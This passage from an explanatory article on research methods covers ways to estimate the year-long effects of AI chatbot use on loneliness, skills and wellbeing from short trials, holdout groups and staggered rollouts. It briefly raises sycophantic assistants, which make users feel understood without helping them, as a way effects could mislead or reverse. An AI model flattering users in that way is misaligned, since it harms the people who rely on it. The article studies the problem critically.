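E[h(S, X) | Z = 1] − E[h(S, X) | Z = 0]

If the prediction is linear, this means multiplying each short-term effect by its panel coefficient and adding the results. Suppose the chatbot raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations at four weeks and cuts time with friends by 0.20, and the panel coefficients are 0.6 for loneliness and −0.15 for time with friends. The predicted effect after a year is (0.10 × 0.6) + (−0.20 × −0.15) = 0.09.

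Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that among people with the same S and X, knowing their trial group wouldn't help to predict Y. It fails if the chatbot affects later loneliness in a way that the four-week survey misses. For example, a user might stop answering messages from friends abroad, with no effect on either measure at first, and lose touch with them by the autumn. Surrogacy can also fail if something unrecorded, such as shyness, affects both the early and late outcomes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) analyses this problem.

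Comparability means that S and X predict Y in the same way in the trial as in the panel. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising in which this fails. Clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait gets clicks without interesting people in the product. Similarly, people in a panel who felt understood by an ordinary assistant after a month might be doing better a year later. But a sycophantic assistant could make people in a trial feel understood without helping them, and the index would predict a benefit that doesn't occur.

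Researchers can't tell from the two datasets alone whether these assumptions hold, but they can bound the error if surrogacy fails. If they assume that the missed routes change Y by at most c, the true effect lies within c of the estimate. With c = 0.10, the prediction of 0.09 becomes a range from −0.01 to 0.19, before allowing for chance.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which had nine years of data on its 5,445 participants. They set the later outcomes aside and built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites. The programme had actually raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

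| Data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First four quarters | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| First six quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, while assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice as large as the truth. With only one quarter, the index was far too low. Six quarters is a sixth of nine years. The same proportion would be about two months for a one-year effect of chatbot use, but that may not be enough. The nine-year average included the quarters used to predict it, which made it easier to predict than employment in the ninth year alone.

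*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another close match. After the first month, its estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

### When use continues after the trial

Unlike job training, assistant use is ongoing. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that for ongoing treatments the ordinary surrogate index estimates the effect of a short period of use followed by none, rather than the effect of continued use. In the carryover model with r = 0.95, four weeks of chatbot use followed by 48 weeks without it would leave an effect of 0.02, compared with 0.93 for using it all year.

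Their own method projects outcomes forward one week at a time. Within each trial group, researchers estimate how one week's outcomes depend on those of the weeks before. They use this relationship to predict outcomes for the first week after the trial, then use that prediction to predict the next week's, and so on. The difference between the two groups' final predictions is the estimated effect. The method accounts for continued use because the relationship in the treatment group comes from people who were still using the product. It requires that each week's recorded outcomes capture everything about earlier use that affects later outcomes, and that the relationship between weeks stays the same.

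Huang and colleagues tested this on two experiments with the search function of WeChat, a Chinese social app. They measured how many days a week people searched. The first experiment followed 1.3 million people for seven weeks, and the effect rose sharply before levelling off. Using data from only the first two weeks, the method predicted an effect for week seven that was 5% too high. The second experiment followed 3.6 million people for 20 weeks. The effect fluctuated for seven weeks and then declined, and the method predicted the decline using data from the first eight to ten weeks. Averaged over both experiments, the method's bias was 59.8% lower than that of two simpler methods.

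However, errors build up when each prediction depends on the last. The simplest method, which assumes that the effect will stay at its average so far, had a lower mean squared error in five of its six comparisons in the paper's main results. That measure counts noise as well as bias, and a chatbot trial with a thousand people would be far noisier. In the carryover model, estimating r as 0.90 instead of 0.95 would cut the predicted effect after a year from 0.93 to 0.50. If the second WeChat experiment had ended in week seven, the data would have contained no clear sign of the decline.

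*Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) offers an alternative method that works even if some of the effect doesn't pass through the recorded outcomes. But the method assumes that the changes seen during the experiment continue in the same way.

### What the user learns and what the product learns

An effect can grow because the user changes or because the product adapts to the user. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) of Google studied how users change. People who see poor ads may learn to ignore ads, which the researchers call ads blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect, which they call sightedness.

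To measure this learning, researchers show one group the new advertisements every day. Each day they also show them to a fresh random sample of people who normally see the old ones. Both groups see the same kind of advertisements that day, so a difference in how often they click reflects what the first group has learned. At Google, the difference after t days followed a curve close to

α(1 − e^(−βt))

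which rises quickly and then levels off at α. The carryover model has the same shape, with r in place of e^(−β) when t counts weeks. The speed β was similar for different changes to the advertisements, while the eventual size α varied. Researchers could therefore take β from earlier long experiments and estimate only α from a new, shorter one. Studies of this kind led Google to halve the number of search advertisements on mobile devices.

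If researchers knew that r was 0.95 for loneliness, they could multiply a four-week effect and its uncertainty by five to get the effect after a year. An estimate of 0.19 from the trial with 500 people per group would become 0.93, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.6. But they would first need several long trials to find out whether loneliness has a stable rate.

Hohnhold and colleagues say much of their method isn't specific to advertising. For example, a researcher could put a few harmless errors in an assistant's answers and check whether people who have used it for six months accept more of them than first-time users do.

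This comparison becomes ambiguous if the assistant has a memory. Long-term users might follow its advice more often because they have come to trust it, or because the advice now suits them better. A third group can separate these explanations. This group also uses the assistant for six months, but the researchers freeze its memory at the start. The table shows invented results for a warm assistant.

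| Group | Minutes of use a day |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant throughout | 10 |
| Warm assistant for the first time today | 12 |
| Warm assistant for six months, memory frozen | 15 |
| Warm assistant for six months, memory updated | 19 |

Of the 9 extra minutes, 2 are the immediate effect of warmth, 3 come from changes in the user and 4 from personalisation. A frozen memory may be out of date after six months and make the assistant worse.

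Personalisation could make short trials underestimate later effects. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* studied Freadom, an English-learning app for children in India. In a trial with 7,750 students, personalised recommendations raised use of the app by 14% and use of the section containing them by 60%. Over five months of deployment, the estimated effects were 2.5 times those in the trial. The later estimates came from comparing students on either side of an eligibility threshold, so differences between the students or the methods might explain part of the gap.

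### Holdout groups

Online platforms run thousands of experiments a year, so their researchers have some idea of how often early results mislead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects seldom change direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Effect sizes are less stable. When Pandora, a music service, varied how much advertising people heard, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

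Reversals mostly involved pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from online game players, or the quality of what users saw. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked sensational videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

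Making an assistant more sycophantic is probably closer to these changes in quality than to a typical Netflix experiment, so the 95% figure is not very reassuring. The platforms also mostly measured use and revenue, and an effect on use could keep the same direction for years while an effect on wellbeing reversed.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. One way to run such an experiment is to keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get new features. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used Facebook's holdout group as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

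An AI company could hold out a feature such as memory or a warmer style. Withholding the whole assistant would just send people to a rival. The company would have to:

- choose the group at random from new users, before they form habits;
- keep the feature off for a year or more on all their devices, while giving everyone the same security and safety fixes;
- survey both groups and test their unaided skills, including people who have stopped using the product;
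- decide in advance what evidence of harm, in either group, would end the experiment.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the company would need about 12,600 people to answer the final survey. If only 30% of participants answered, it would have to enrol about 42,000, and the low response rate could bias the result. Enrolling that many people would be easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The larger drawbacks are having to maintain two versions of the product and withhold a feature that might be helping people.

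### When the assistant changes during the study

Even if one feature stays off, updates to the model behind the assistant make the treatment a sequence of versions, as they would in a SMART. Sigerson and colleagues suggest writing the potential outcome as a function of the whole sequence. They list estimating the long-term effect of the final version as an open problem.

The results of the four-week ChatGPT trial may not apply to later models, because versions can differ in important ways. According to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the MIT lab that ran the trial found that a newer model did significantly better in simulated mental-health crises.

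A trial that keeps people on one version of an assistant will eventually be out of date, but it can still show how quickly effects build up and fade. Researchers can run such a trial without a company's help if they use an open-weight model. They could take the carryover, r, from that trial and use short trials to measure what a week with each new version adds. This approach assumes that carryover depends more on people than on the version, which researchers could check only by running a second long trial with a different version.

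Staggered entry lets researchers study the updates. They recruit everyone at once, then randomly assign each person to get the assistant in January, in April or not at all during the study. Suppose the company releases a new version at the start of April. The table uses invented numbers to show how many points lonelier each group is than the people without the assistant.

| Group | End of March | End of June |
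|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 2 | 5 |
| Started in April | Not started | 4 |

In the April group, the new version alone adds 4 points in three months. Without that group, the rise from 2 to 5 points would look like harm building up with use. If the effects simply add up, only 1 of the 2 points from the old version has lasted, which is a carryover of a half per quarter, or about 0.95 per week. More of the original effect may have lasted if people who are used to the old version react less to the new one.

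The start dates have to be random, because people who choose to start early may differ from those who start late.

### When other people's use affects the comparison group

Over a year, one person's use can affect other people. A pupil without an assistant may lose their study group because classmates ask a chatbot instead, and their teacher may start setting different homework. An employer may raise targets for everyone, including people who work without an assistant. These changes affect the control group too, so comparing users with non-users can miss them.

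Let Y(a, p) be a pupil's score on an unaided test, where a is their own use and p is the share of the class using the assistant. In an invented example, the average scores are:

| Share of the class using the assistant | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 70 |
| Half | 68 | 69 |
| Everyone | 66 | |

Randomising pupils within a class gives 68 − 69 = −1 point. Randomising whole classes gives 66 − 70 = −4 points. The second estimate is more useful to a school deciding whether to give everyone the assistant. Spillovers can also hide a benefit, for example if users teach their friends what they learned.

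A trial that randomises whole classes needs more pupils than one that randomises individuals, because classmates tend to have similar scores. With m pupils in each class and a correlation of ρ between classmates' scores, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many. For classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, that is 3.4 times as many, so detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 1,190 pupils in 48 classes, instead of 350 randomised individually.

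Researchers can measure all four scores in the table by randomly assigning classes to no use, half use or full use, then choosing the users at random within the half-use classes. They can also randomise when whole schools start, which combines group assignment with staggered entry. Schools may be more willing to join if they know all of them will get the assistant eventually. But once the last school starts, no unexposed schools remain for comparison, so the trial can't compare use with no use for longer than the time between the first and last start dates.

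Even whole schools aren't isolated, because pupils in control schools have friends elsewhere and many use chatbots at home as non-users become scarce. Randomising towns would capture more of the spillovers but would be expensive and leave few groups to compare. If AI changes what employers across a country expect of school leavers, no town in that country can serve as an unaffected control.
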